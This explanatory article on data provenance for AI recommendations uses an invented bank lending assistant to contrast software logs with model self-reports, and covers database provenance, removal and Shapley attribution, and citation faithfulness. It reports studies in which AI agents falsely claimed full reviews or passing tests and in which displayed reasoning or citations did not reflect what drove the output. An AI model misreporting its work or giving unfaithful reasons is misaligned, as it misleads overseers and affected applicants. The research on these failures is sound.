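# Data provenance for AI recommendations: which data produced an output, and whether displayed reasoning explains it

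## What does an AI system show when it displays its sources and reasoning?

Data provenance is information about where data came from and what happened to it on the way. For an AI system that recommends decisions, provenance also covers the output, including which records reached the system, what the software did with them, and how the recommendation came about. Many such systems now display some of this information beside the recommendation, in forms such as links to source records, a diagram of the data's path through the organisation's databases, or a few paragraphs of step-by-step reasoning. These displays can look equally official, but ordinary software compiles some of them as it runs, while the AI model generates others as text, by the same process that generates the recommendation.

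### One request, from record to screen

In an invented example, a bank uses a lending assistant, an AI system that reads an applicant's file and recommends "approve" or "decline" to a loan officer. For one application, the assistant receives five records. Record 3 lists missed payments on an earlier loan, record 5 is a note about the applicant's postcode, and the other three hold routine details such as income and employment. The assistant recommends "decline", cites record 3 and displays several lines of reasoning about the missed payments. The postcode does not appear in the answer or the reasoning.

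Record 3 began as entries in the bank's payment system, each with an amount, a due date and a date of receipt. Other programs then merged duplicates, put the dates into one format and applied a rule for when a late payment counts as missed. The data's lineage is the recorded path from the payment system through each of these steps. A mistake at any step can affect the record the assistant receives. For example, if the rule counts a payment that arrived one day late as missed, the record will be wrong, and the assistant may reason sensibly from a false fact.

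When the loan officer submits the application, search software selects the records that seem relevant, a step called retrieval. Often it converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then picks the records whose embeddings are closest to that of the request. The software combines these records with the bank's instructions and the officer's question into one long text, the context, which is everything the model receives for this request. This design is known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It lets a model use private or recent records that were never part of its training.

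The context then goes to a large language model. This is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. During training, the developer's software adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts a huge body of text well, and further training shapes how it responds to requests. The weights normally stay fixed once the model is in use.

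Both the five records in the context and the model's training text can therefore affect the bank's answer. A list of retrieved records covers only the context. If the training text contained many passages linking certain neighbourhoods with unpaid debts, the model may have that association in its weights, and nobody could find it by reading the applicant's file.

Many models generate intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a recent class of "reasoning systems" that use extra computing power for these steps, with marked gains in mathematics, coding and science. The model generates both the chain of thought and the answer one token at a time, calculating each token from the text before it. In the lending case, the model writes a chain of thought that goes over the missed payments and ends in a refusal, then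 answers "decline" with a "3" as the citation. The bank's interface turns the "3" into a link to the record and shows the reasoning in a side panel. Some products instead show a reasoning summary, which is a shortened rewrite of the chain of thought.

The loan officer now has a recommendation, a source that does list missed payments, and a coherent argument linking the two. But the officer cannot tell whether the missed payments produced the refusal. The note about the postcode was also in the context and may have caused the refusal, alone or together with record 3. A pattern from training may also have caused it. The same screen could appear in all of these cases. The difference matters to the applicant, because a postcode can stand in for income or ethnicity, and to a bank that has to defend the decision.

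### What the software recorded and what the model wrote

A first step is to identify what produced each item on the screen. A system log is a record written by the software around the model. For example, the bank's retrieval program can log that it fetched records 1 to 5 at 10:42 and placed them in the context. It writes this entry by a fixed rule, without the language model. A self-report is text the model generates about its own sources or reasons. The "3" in the lending assistant's answer and the reasoning about missed payments are both self-reports.

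Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps by calling tools such as search or file access. They call a link "instrumented" if the software emits it during the run, "declared" if the agent asserts it, and "inferred" if somebody establishes it afterwards, for instance by removing an input and running the agent again. They rank declared links, including generated citations, as the weakest. Under this scheme a reasoning trace is declared, because the model generates it and it is not an observation of the computation that led to the output.

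If the bank's software saves the chain of thought in a time-stamped log file, the file is good evidence that the model generated those words at that time, but saving them does not show whether they accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

Commercial products often put the two kinds of record side by side. Palantir, an American company that sells data software to businesses and armed forces, is a useful example because its public documentation is detailed. In *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity*, its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar (2023), said the technical needs of military AI include the ability to track "the provenance and lineage of data and models" and a persistent, reliable audit trail.

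Palantir's *AI ethics and governance* groups the features of AIP, the company's AI platform, under responsible AI themes. "Traceable" includes data lineage, workflow lineage and audit logs. "Explainable" includes a debug view in AIP Logic, the tool customers use to build functions around a language model. Palantir says this view provides "visibility into chain-of-thought reasoning and tool orchestration". The company is describing what its own product displays, and the document includes no test of whether the displayed reasoning matches the model's computation.

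The three "Traceable" features are all records that ordinary software keeps:

- Data lineage is an interactive map of datasets. According to Palantir's *Data Lineage*, a user can expand the ancestors and descendants of a dataset, see when the platform last built it and read the code that generated it. In the lending case this would lead from record 3 back to the payment system, and to the rule about late payments.
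- Workflow lineage maps the application built on top of the data. Palantir's *Workflow Lineage* lists the objects, actions, functions, language models and applications that a user can inspect there, and the places that use a given column of data. A bank could find out from it whether the postcode field feeds the lending application at all.
- Audit logs, as Palantir's *Monitor audit logs* sets out, capture who performed an action, what the action was, when it happened and which resources it involved.

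The lineage maps show how data and software connect in general. An execution trace is a closer record of a single recommendation. Palantir's *AIP observability* describes the trace as following one run across functions, actions and language models, with access to the prompts (the text sent to the model).

The debug view is harder to classify because it mixes the two kinds. Palantir's *Getting started* describes a panel that opens after a run and displays the model's chain of thought along with prompts and tool calls. The tool calls are tied to what the software did. Palantir's *Core concepts* explains that a language model can only request a tool call, which AIP Logic then executes within the permissions of the user who started the run. If the panel lists a database query, the platform has a record of running it. No such record supports the chain of thought. Chatbots on the platform have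 a similar display, a "View reasoning" button below each response, which Palantir's *Tools* says opens the "LLM reasoning process used to generate the response". The display can't support that wording. The button opens text that the model generated, and calling this text the process "used" assumes that it describes how the model produced the response, which is what the loan officer wants to find out.

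### How logs fail and how self-reports fail

A log usually fails by leaving something out. The programmers who wrote the logging code decided which events to record, and they may have missed some. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that audit records for Microsoft's Copilot assistant omitted details of some files it used, until Microsoft corrected the fault in August 2025. An investigator who relied on those records would have concluded that Copilot had not used those files.

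Logs also expire, and not everyone can read them. Palantir says that the execution history in AIP observability goes back seven days, although customers can export logs and keep them longer, and that in AIP Logic's default mode users see only the logs of runs they started. An applicant who disputed the refusal a month later would depend on what the bank had chosen to export and was willing to share.

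The other danger is that someone alters the record. Palantir says its audit logs are append-only by design, meaning the system adds entries without rewriting old ones, and that it tightly restricts access to the archive. It also offers to help customers remove information from stored logs where the law requires it. This is reasonable, since a log can contain personal data that the bank has no right to keep, but it means someone can change the record. The published descriptions of the observability and provenance systems that Wang and colleagues compared mention no signing of traces and no way to detect tampering, so anyone reading such a trace has to trust whoever holds it.

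These faults lie in the software or the people who run it, and an engineer can look for them by comparing the log with other logs or reading the code. A self-report, however, can be false even when every log is complete and untouched. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often this happens in one kind of work. They asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service or check a collection of mathematical proofs. Each task's files could all fit in the model's context at once. The researchers used the full transcript of every run to determine which files the agent had opened. They leniently counted a file as opened if a single line unique to it appeared anywhere in the output of the agent's tools.

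In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. A separate language model compared the agent's final report with the list of unread files. Of the incomplete runs, 52.8% ended in a report that explicitly claimed a full review, and another 27.5% ended in one that did not disclose the unread files. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The five tasks were built to be demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably bring out the behaviour, so the percentages do not indicate how often agents misreport in general. The results do show that an agent can give a false report even when its transcript is accurate, and every model in the test did so.

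Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They compared each agent's closing message with the log of its tool calls. On average, the message referred to 9.4% of the actions. Some omission is expected in a summary, since the median session had 59 actions and the median message had four claims. But even the types of action were hard to recover from the message. When the researchers gave a language model only the closing message and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the log, it scored about 0.2 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Some claims also had no support in the log. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log showed searches through the test files and no run of the tests.

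The same study compared the closing messages with the plans agents had stated beforehand. When an agent kept to its plan, its message matched the log. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more the sequence of actions in its message resembled the plan and the less it resembled what the agent had done. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion about intent or cause, but they mention as one possible cause that training favours coherent narratives.

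In both studies, the researchers could catch the misstatements because the self-reports described actions that software had logged. A loan officer could likewise check a statement that the assistant had consulted all five records. But the bank's software logs what entered the context and what text came out, not the reason for the recommendation, so nobody could use the logs to check a statement that the assistant recommended "decline" because of the missed payments.

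## When does a piece of data count as having produced an output?

The bank's logs could not show whether the missed payments produced the refusal. The same kind of question has an exact answer for an ordinary database query.

### Exact provenance in a database

Suppose the bank keeps tables of loans, missed payments and court judgments for debt. An employee runs a query for the name of every customer who has a loan with a missed payment on it, or a court judgment. The result includes an invented customer, Ana Ruiz, and three rows bear on that:

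- x, in the loans table: Ana Ruiz holds loan 17.
- y, in the missed payments table: the March payment on loan 17 did not arrive.
- z, in the judgments table: a court has ruled against Ana Ruiz over a debt.

Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, separated two kinds of provenance for such a result. Where-provenance is the set of places the query copied a value from. The name "Ana Ruiz" comes from the name cells in x and z, and nothing comes from y, which holds only a loan number and a date. Why-provenance is the source data that accounts for the result being there. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, explain it using "witnesses", each a set of rows that is enough to put the name in the result. Ruiz has two witnesses, {x, y} and {z}, so row y is part of the why-provenance even though none of its contents appear in the result.

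*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) introduced a third kind, how-provenance. Each row carries its label through the query. When the query combines two rows, the database multiplies their labels. When it can reach the same result in more than one way, it adds the expressions for each way. Ruiz's name gets the expression xy + z, meaning "x and y together, or z alone".

Setting each absent row to 0 in the expression shows whether the name stays in the result, without running the query again. If the court cancels its judgment and the bank deletes z, the expression becomes xy + 0 = xy, so the name stays. If the bank then deletes y, the expression becomes x·0 + 0 = 0, and the name drops out.

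The user can also calculate degrees of trust from the same expression. In one scheme from *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance* (Tannen, 2017), the user multiplies the confidence scores of rows used together and takes the highest score among the alternatives. If confidence is 0.9 in x, 0.6 in y and 0.8 in z, then x and y together score 0.54 and z alone scores 0.8, so Ruiz's entry scores 0.8. Without z, it scores 0.54.

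A plain list of contributing rows, such as {x, y, z}, doesn't show whether the query needed all of them. Tannen describes tracking only joint use as "basically like keeping a log". Green and colleagues give an example of two results that both draw on rows r and s, where the query can derive the first from r alone and the second from s alone. Deleting r removes the first result and leaves the second, but both results have the same list, {r, s}.

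Even how-provenance has limits. Its expressions depend on how a query is written. Cheney and colleagues show that two queries which always return the same rows can produce different expressions because one takes a redundant step. Missing rows are also hard to handle. If a query selects customers with no missed payments, the result depends on a row that doesn't exist and so has no label. Tannen still listed such negative information as an open problem in 2017.

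### Why a neural network gives no such expression

Database provenance stays readable because most rows don't contribute to a given result. The query never combines another customer's row with Ruiz's rows, so that row's label is never attached to her entry. A language model also consists of simple operations, mostly multiplications and additions, but almost all of its training data contributes to each output. The adjustments from all the training examples add up in the same weights, and the model uses those weights to calculate every token.

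The context blends together in a similar way. When the usual kind of network calculates a token, it gives every earlier token some weight above zero, however tiny. If an engineer carried labels through the whole calculation, the final expression would be correct but useless to the loan officer, because it would contain every word of the five records and every document in the training text.

For a model, then, "produced" has to be a matter of degree. It also differs from three other relations that people often mean when they say an answer came from some data. The table defines all four relations and gives a case for each from the lending example in which only that relation holds.

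| Relation | Definition | A case where it holds alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | There is a recorded path for the data from its source, through each transformation, to the point of use. | The applicant's old phone number has a documented path into the assistant's database, but the search does not retrieve it. |
| Access | The data was available to the model for this request, for example in its context. | An employee pastes in a notice about office hours. Nobody recorded its origin, and the answer would be the same without it. |
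| Support | The source, read on its own, backs the statement attached to it. | A credit agency that the bank never contacted has a file listing the same missed payments. |
| Influence | Changing or removing the data would change the output or its probability. | An old web page in the training text, of which nobody kept a record, strengthened the model's association between a neighbourhood and debt. |

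(Some database papers use "lineage" for the set of all contributing rows, which is a different notion from the recorded path meant here.)

Anyone who has a response and its source document can check whether the source supports the response. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), raters judge whether all the information in a response can be verified from the source document, which requires no knowledge of how the model works. Whether the source influenced the response is a fact about the model, and nobody can establish it by reading the source.

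*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers use "attribution" both for finding sources that support an output and for finding training data that influenced it. The paper calls the first "corroborative" and the second "contributive". According to the paper, a source that confirms a statement does little to explain why the model generated it. Methods that estimate the influence of training data also sometimes pick out documents whose content has nothing to do with the output.

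### Measuring influence by removal

The simplest test of influence is to remove something and see what changes, which is called ablation. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 methods for explaining models use this idea. They traced it to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", which compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance. The 26 methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they measure, and how they turn the measurements into a score.

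For the lending assistant, the behaviour of interest is the probability that it recommends "decline", written P(decline). The bank could estimate it by running the same request many times and counting the refusals. The influence of a record is P(decline) with all the records minus P(decline) with that record left out. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Records in the context | P(decline) | Influence of the missing record |
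|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.90 | |
| All except record 3 (missed payments) | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| All except record 5 (postcode note) | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The assistant cited record 3, but leaving it out hardly changes the recommendation. Leaving out record 5, which the assistant never mentioned, makes approval the more likely outcome. Record 3's small effect also takes many runs to measure. With 100 runs for each version of the context, chance alone would typically move the difference by about 0.04, so the bank could not distinguish an influence of 0.02 from none.

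These scores apply only to the recommendation. If the bank had measured the probability that the assistant writes "the applicant missed several payments", record 3 might well have scored close to 1, because the model would be unlikely to write that sentence without it. Record 3 can therefore be the source of the sentence about missed payments and have almost no effect on the refusal. A citation beside the sentence does not show the officer whether anyone tested the record's effect on the sentence or on the refusal.

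### When two records each suffice

Testing influence by removing one record at a time can mislead when the evidence overlaps. Suppose two records, A and B, each describe the same unpaid debt. P(decline) is 0.1 with neither record in the context and 0.9 with either one or both. Removing only A or only B leaves the probability at 0.9, so each record gets an influence of 0, although together they raise the probability by 0.8. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that an outcome has more than one sufficient cause.

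*The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same difficulty with a research group's citations. If every paper has several authors in the group, removing any one researcher leaves the total number of citations unchanged, yet it would be odd to conclude that none of them contributed. One remedy is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. A record's Shapley value is the average change in P(decline) when that record is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the records one at a time, starting from none.

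Records A and B can be added in two orders. In either order, the first record raises P(decline) from 0.1 to 0.9, a change of 0.8, and the second adds nothing. Each record's average contribution is (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4, and the two averages add up to the full 0.8.

This fixes the zeros but loses some information. Suppose instead that the model refuses only when it sees both records, perhaps because one names the debtor and the other gives the amount:

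| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Removal score of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either record suffices | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both records are needed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The Shapley values are the same in both cases, but a database would mark the first A + B and the second AB. An applicant who gets record A corrected will still be refused in the first case, but probably not in the second. The four probabilities in each row are more useful than either score.

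Livshits and colleagues discuss another way to assign credit, called the causal effect. It compares the expected result with and without an item when all the other items are randomly present or absent. For two records that each suffice, it also gives each 0.4. But for three such records, the Shapley value gives each about 0.27, while the causal effect gives each 0.2. They favour the Shapley value for its mathematical properties and wide use, but say the case for one measure over another is not yet settled.

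Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, take the opposite view of duplicates. Their score counts only information that the rest of the context lacks, so that repeating a claim cannot make it look better supported. In their example, somebody asks the way to a café. A says to turn left, B repeats it, and C gives contrary directions. They want A to get the credit for the left turn and B to get almost none. But their formal result gives exact duplicates a score of zero each, so if A and B use the same words, neither gets any credit. That is reasonable for a measure of unique information, but it doesn't explain why the person turned left, which is also the problem with removal.

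Overlap is common because retrieval software looks for texts that resemble the request, and such texts often resemble each other. Calculating exact Shapley values for them also takes a lot of computation, since the model must run on every combination of records, which means 32 combinations for five records and more than a million for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) finds the calculation feasible only for small numbers of documents. It also cautions that one step assumes the documents are independent, which is unrealistic when they are retrieved for the same query.

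A record can also duplicate something the model learned in training. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) examined this with probes, small classifiers that predict the source of an answer from the model's internal state. When memory and context were each enough to answer a question, the probes attributed the answer to the context in 87.1% of cases. Even in those cases, deleting the passage from the context could leave the answer unchanged, because the model could supply it from memory.

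### What takes the removed record's place

Deleting record 3 leaves the assistant with no payment history, so it does not show how the assistant would treat an applicant who had paid on time. If the bank instead replaced record 3 with a clean history, P(decline) might fall to 0.60 (again an invented number), and the influence of the missed payments would be 0.30 rather than 0.02. Both figures are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes. An applicant who says the missed payments are an error needs the 0.30 figure, which compares them with a clean history.

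The same choice arises for the postcode. Deleting the note tests whether mentioning a postcode matters, while swapping in a note about another area tests whether a different address would have changed the recommendation. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) used replacement for a related reason. It changed a fact in the retrieved passages to a false one and checked which version the model repeated, because deletion could not show whether the model took its answer from the passage or already knew it.

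*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways to fill in a missing feature for simpler models that work from tables of numbers. The first uses typical values from the whole population and ignores the person's other features. This can create impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The second uses values that fit the rest of the person's data, which avoids impossible combinations but can credit a feature the model never uses. In one test, a model predicted deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The second approach gave some of the credit to body mass index, which was not an input, because it is correlated with the inputs.

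Chen and colleagues argue that the explanation for a refused loan should be "true to the model". They trained a model on real loan data to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by both approaches. They then set the features to their average values one at a time, starting with the highest ranked. Predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the first approach's ranking, so it was the better guide to what an applicant would have to change. The second approach can still reveal that a model relies on a stand-in for information it wasn't given, such as a postcode for ethnicity.

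These choices greatly affect the results. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They conclude that every such method makes assumptions, which researchers should report. The Shapley value depends on assumptions too. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that there are many ways to apply it to a model, with very different results, even though its defenders often point out that it is the only measure satisfying certain reasonable conditions.

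### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

The lending assistant's stated reason, the missed payments, would convince most loan officers. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. If removal gives 0.88 and 0.35, the assistant's explanation is plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

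They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. An explanation that helps people make better decisions may still be unfaithful. In their example, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would do better at their task, but the highlights would not show how the system reached its answers.

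A serious objection is that no short explanation could be faithful. A model carries out billions of operations, many in parallel, while a paragraph presents a few steps in sequence. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models reason, describes the chain of thought as a "lossy projection" of the model's internal states. A model may reach an answer in several ways at once, such as by memory and by a rule of thumb, while the written reasoning captures at most one.

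Jacovi and Goldberg accept much of this. They write that an explanation is an approximation, so it must lose information, and some inputs will always reveal where it differs from the model. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds that when a chain of thought leaves out something influential, it may be incomplete, as any summary is, rather than false.

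This reply is sound only if someone first says what the explanation is for. The loan officer does not need a list of every operation in the network. A narrower question, such as whether the recommendation would probably have been the same without the postcode note, has a short answer that can be right or wrong. Brevity does not excuse the lending assistant for leaving out record 5, since naming it would have taken no more words than naming record 3.

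A test of completeness also has to vary the data whose influence is in question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* mentions one standard, which is whether an observer could reproduce the model's prediction from the explanation. An officer who read about the missed payments would correctly predict "decline" and still know nothing about the postcode. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) has a stricter condition, under which a chain of thought is complete if the prompt adds little information about the answer beyond what the chain of thought provides. The bank could apply this to many files that differ only in the postcode note. The reasoning would fail the test if the assistant wrote the same reasoning about missed payments each time but recommended approval for some postcodes and refusal for others.

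## Does the cited source support the answer, and did the model use it?

When a lending assistant cites record 3 for a recommendation, a loan officer can check the citation by reading that record. This tests citation correctness, which is whether the cited source supports the statement. Citation faithfulness is whether the model relied on the source when it produced the statement. Most published measurements are of correctness, which is easier to test.

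### Measuring citation correctness

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) defines citation recall as the share of statements that their cited sources support. Suppose the lending assistant writes five factual statements with six citations. Three statements have four supporting citations between them, the fourth has two citations that don't support it, and the fifth has none. Precision is then 4/6, or 67%, and recall is 3/5, or 60%.

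Other researchers define recall as the share of a list of correct sources that the model cited, so recall figures from different papers may not be comparable. Precision also has strict and lenient versions. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instructs its judging model to count a cited passage as relevant if it supports some key points of the statement. A record of one missed payment could then count as a relevant source for "the applicant missed several payments and defaulted".

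The judge is often another language model. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) compared one such judge with two physicians on 300 cited medical claims and found 91.3% agreement. They disagreed mostly about claims that took one step of inference from the source. In one case, the source said that a drug was not recommended when a measure of kidney function fell below 30, and the claim was that a patient whose measure was 72 needed no dose adjustment. The physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and the model 68%.

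*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) compiles results for commercial products, including "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. In one evaluation, the cited page supported the claim in 78% of cases for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. Another evaluation scored reports against detailed criteria on 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, an AI search service. The best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The two evaluations use different scales, and both predate the newest models.

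Some errors arise before the model writes its final answer. In a deep research system, several agents may pass findings along, each rewording what it received. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* traced faulty citations in three open-source systems to the agent that introduced them. Fixes based on this diagnosis raised recall by 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7. Software may also shorten documents before giving them to the model, so *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores each citation twice, against the shortened text and against the original. If the bank's software shortened "paid one day late" to "missed payment", the assistant's citation would match the shortened text but not the original.

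### Real sources that do not support the claim

Checking only that a cited source exists can miss most citation errors. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) tested language models on questions about rare neuromuscular diseases and looked up every article number they cited in PubMed, a database of medical literature. Of the 577 numbers Claude Opus 4.6 gave when prompted for citations, 5.9% did not exist and 78.9% belonged to articles in unrelated fields. The articles for the remaining 15.3% only had to concern neuromuscular disease, not support the model's claim. Results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-v3 were similar.

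*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) reported much better results when chatbots searched for studies on the topics of 20 medical reviews. About 3.0% of the 7,676 citations matched to real studies had errors in details such as the year or lead author, and another 23 citations matched no real publication. The tasks differ too much to compare the results directly. Citing by article number also makes small errors more serious, since one wrong digit will often lead to a real but unrelated paper.

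A subtler error is applying real evidence about one drug or disease to another. The document exists and contains the finding, so a check that looks only for the finding will miss the error. The checker must also confirm that the source and the statement concern the same subject, just as the loan officer should confirm that record 3 belongs to this applicant and not to someone with the same name. This takes close reading, and *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that physicians did not reliably distinguish sources that supported a statement from sources that were only on the same topic.

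Requiring exact quotations can make answers easier to check. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested fourteen models on this task, using 222 clinical questions and four sets of medical guidelines. Ordinary software can confirm that a quotation appears word for word in the guideline, but deciding whether it fully supports the claim still takes judgement. For that, the researchers used a language model whose verdicts they had checked against people's.

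A source can also support a statement that is false. *DREAM* (2026) includes a small test of 15 pairs of claims, each with a true version and a false version backed by a source. One false claim, backed by a 2019 study, was that 46% of Bitcoin transactions are illicit, although current data put the share below 1%.

Answers that combine several documents are harder to cite. In *Citation Failure in LLMs*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) describe a question about a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that Kinshasa is the capital and another gives the date of a coup there, so a reader needs both to verify the answer. The researchers built a set of questions with known sources and counted only those a model answered correctly, so that wrong answers would not lower its citation score. When one document was enough, GPT-5.2 cited the right one every time. When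 a question needed a chain of two to four documents, it cited 87.0% of them. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, cited 54.3% on the same multi-document questions, despite scoring above 99% when one document was enough.

### Citing while writing, or afterwards

A system can generate citations along with the text, as the lending assistant does, or draft the text first and look for sources in a separate step. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared four methods of each kind, nearly all using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their "correctness" score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that is low if either is low. "Coverage" is the share of the known correct citations that appear in the response. These are the results they highlight for four datasets:

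| Dataset | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 27% | 74% | 94% | 75% |

Adding citations afterwards gave higher coverage on every dataset and substantially lowered correctness only on FEVER. The FEVER scores are puzzling, however, because a harmonic mean of 94% requires a recall of at least 89%, yet coverage, which the paper defines in nearly the same words as recall, is only 27%. The two must measure different things, but the difference is unclear from the definitions.

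Human checkers also found every claim properly backed more often when the model added citations afterwards (78% of responses) than when it cited as it wrote (69%). Giving the model retrieved documents mattered more than when it added citations. On FEVER, retrieval raised correctness from 27% to 77% when the model cited as it wrote. For high-stakes uses, Saxena and colleagues recommend starting with retrieval and adding citations afterwards.

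That is sensible advice for a reader who wants to verify facts, but it does not help an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused a loan. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) points out that citations found by a separate search after the answer is written are unfaithful by design, because the search plays no part in producing the answer. Such a search could attach record 3 to a sentence about missed payments even if record 3 had never been in the assistant's context.

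The two purposes can also require opposite behaviour. Buchmann and Gurevych want a model to cite a relevant document even when it already knows the fact, so that the reader can verify the fact. Wallat and colleagues want a model that answers from memory to leave out the citation or to name "model memory" as the source.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the document was in the model's context, supports the claim and had a causal effect on it. They illustrate the last condition with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" and a document that gives the answer as Berlin. A model might take the answer from the document and cite it. Or it might produce the answer from its training and then cite the document because it matches, which is called post-rationalization. The reader sees the same answer and citation in both cases.

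To look for post-rationalization, the researchers tested whether irrelevant changes to the context could alter the citations. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, had trained to answer with citations. The test had four steps:

1. The model answered a question from five retrieved passages. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it wrote "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2.
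2. The researchers copied the cited words, usually about four tokens, to the end of another document. In this example they added "Carl Weathers" to a text about President Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered document in its context.
4. The researchers checked whether the model now cited the altered document for the same words. In the example it did, alongside passages 1 and 2.

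They planted words in three kinds of document. They discarded cases where the original words did not recur in the new answer, because there was no longer a matching statement to compare.

| Document that received the words | Cases | Words recurred | Model cited the document | Share of recurring cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random document | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant document that the model had not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
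| Document that the model had cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The paper's headline claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness is based on how often Command R+ cited a document that the researchers had altered to attract a citation. The figure does not measure how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. It would fall to 39% if the discarded cases counted as cases in which the model did not follow the planted words.

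Wallat and colleagues tested whether the planted words gave the model enough information to answer. In cases where the model had cited an altered document, they gave it only that document. The original words reappeared in 14% to 21% of those cases, compared with at least 30% when the model received documents it had originally cited. Most altered documents therefore probably did not contain enough to produce the answer. But the low figure for the original documents shows that the answers were unstable, which makes any comparison between two runs less certain.

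### Repeating the test with a control

Some of the second-run citations might have appeared without any planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control run and subtracted the control run's citation rate from the rate after planting. They call the difference the attributable rate.

Khan and Bhuyan's base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. It answered questions from four datasets, using five passages per question and giving exactly one citation per sentence. They then took four consecutive words from a sentence in the model's answer and added them to a different passage. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman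 cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the context.

The table shows how often the base model cited the altered passage, split by whether the original answer had already cited that passage. If it had not, a citation counted only if it was on the sentence that supplied the planted words. If it had cited the passage for another sentence, a citation anywhere in the new answer counted.

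| Dataset | Uncited passage, words planted | Uncited passage, control | Already cited passage, words planted | Already cited passage, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 0% | 84.1% | 100% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 0% | 78.9% | 100% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 0% | 82.0% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 0% | 89.6% | 100% |

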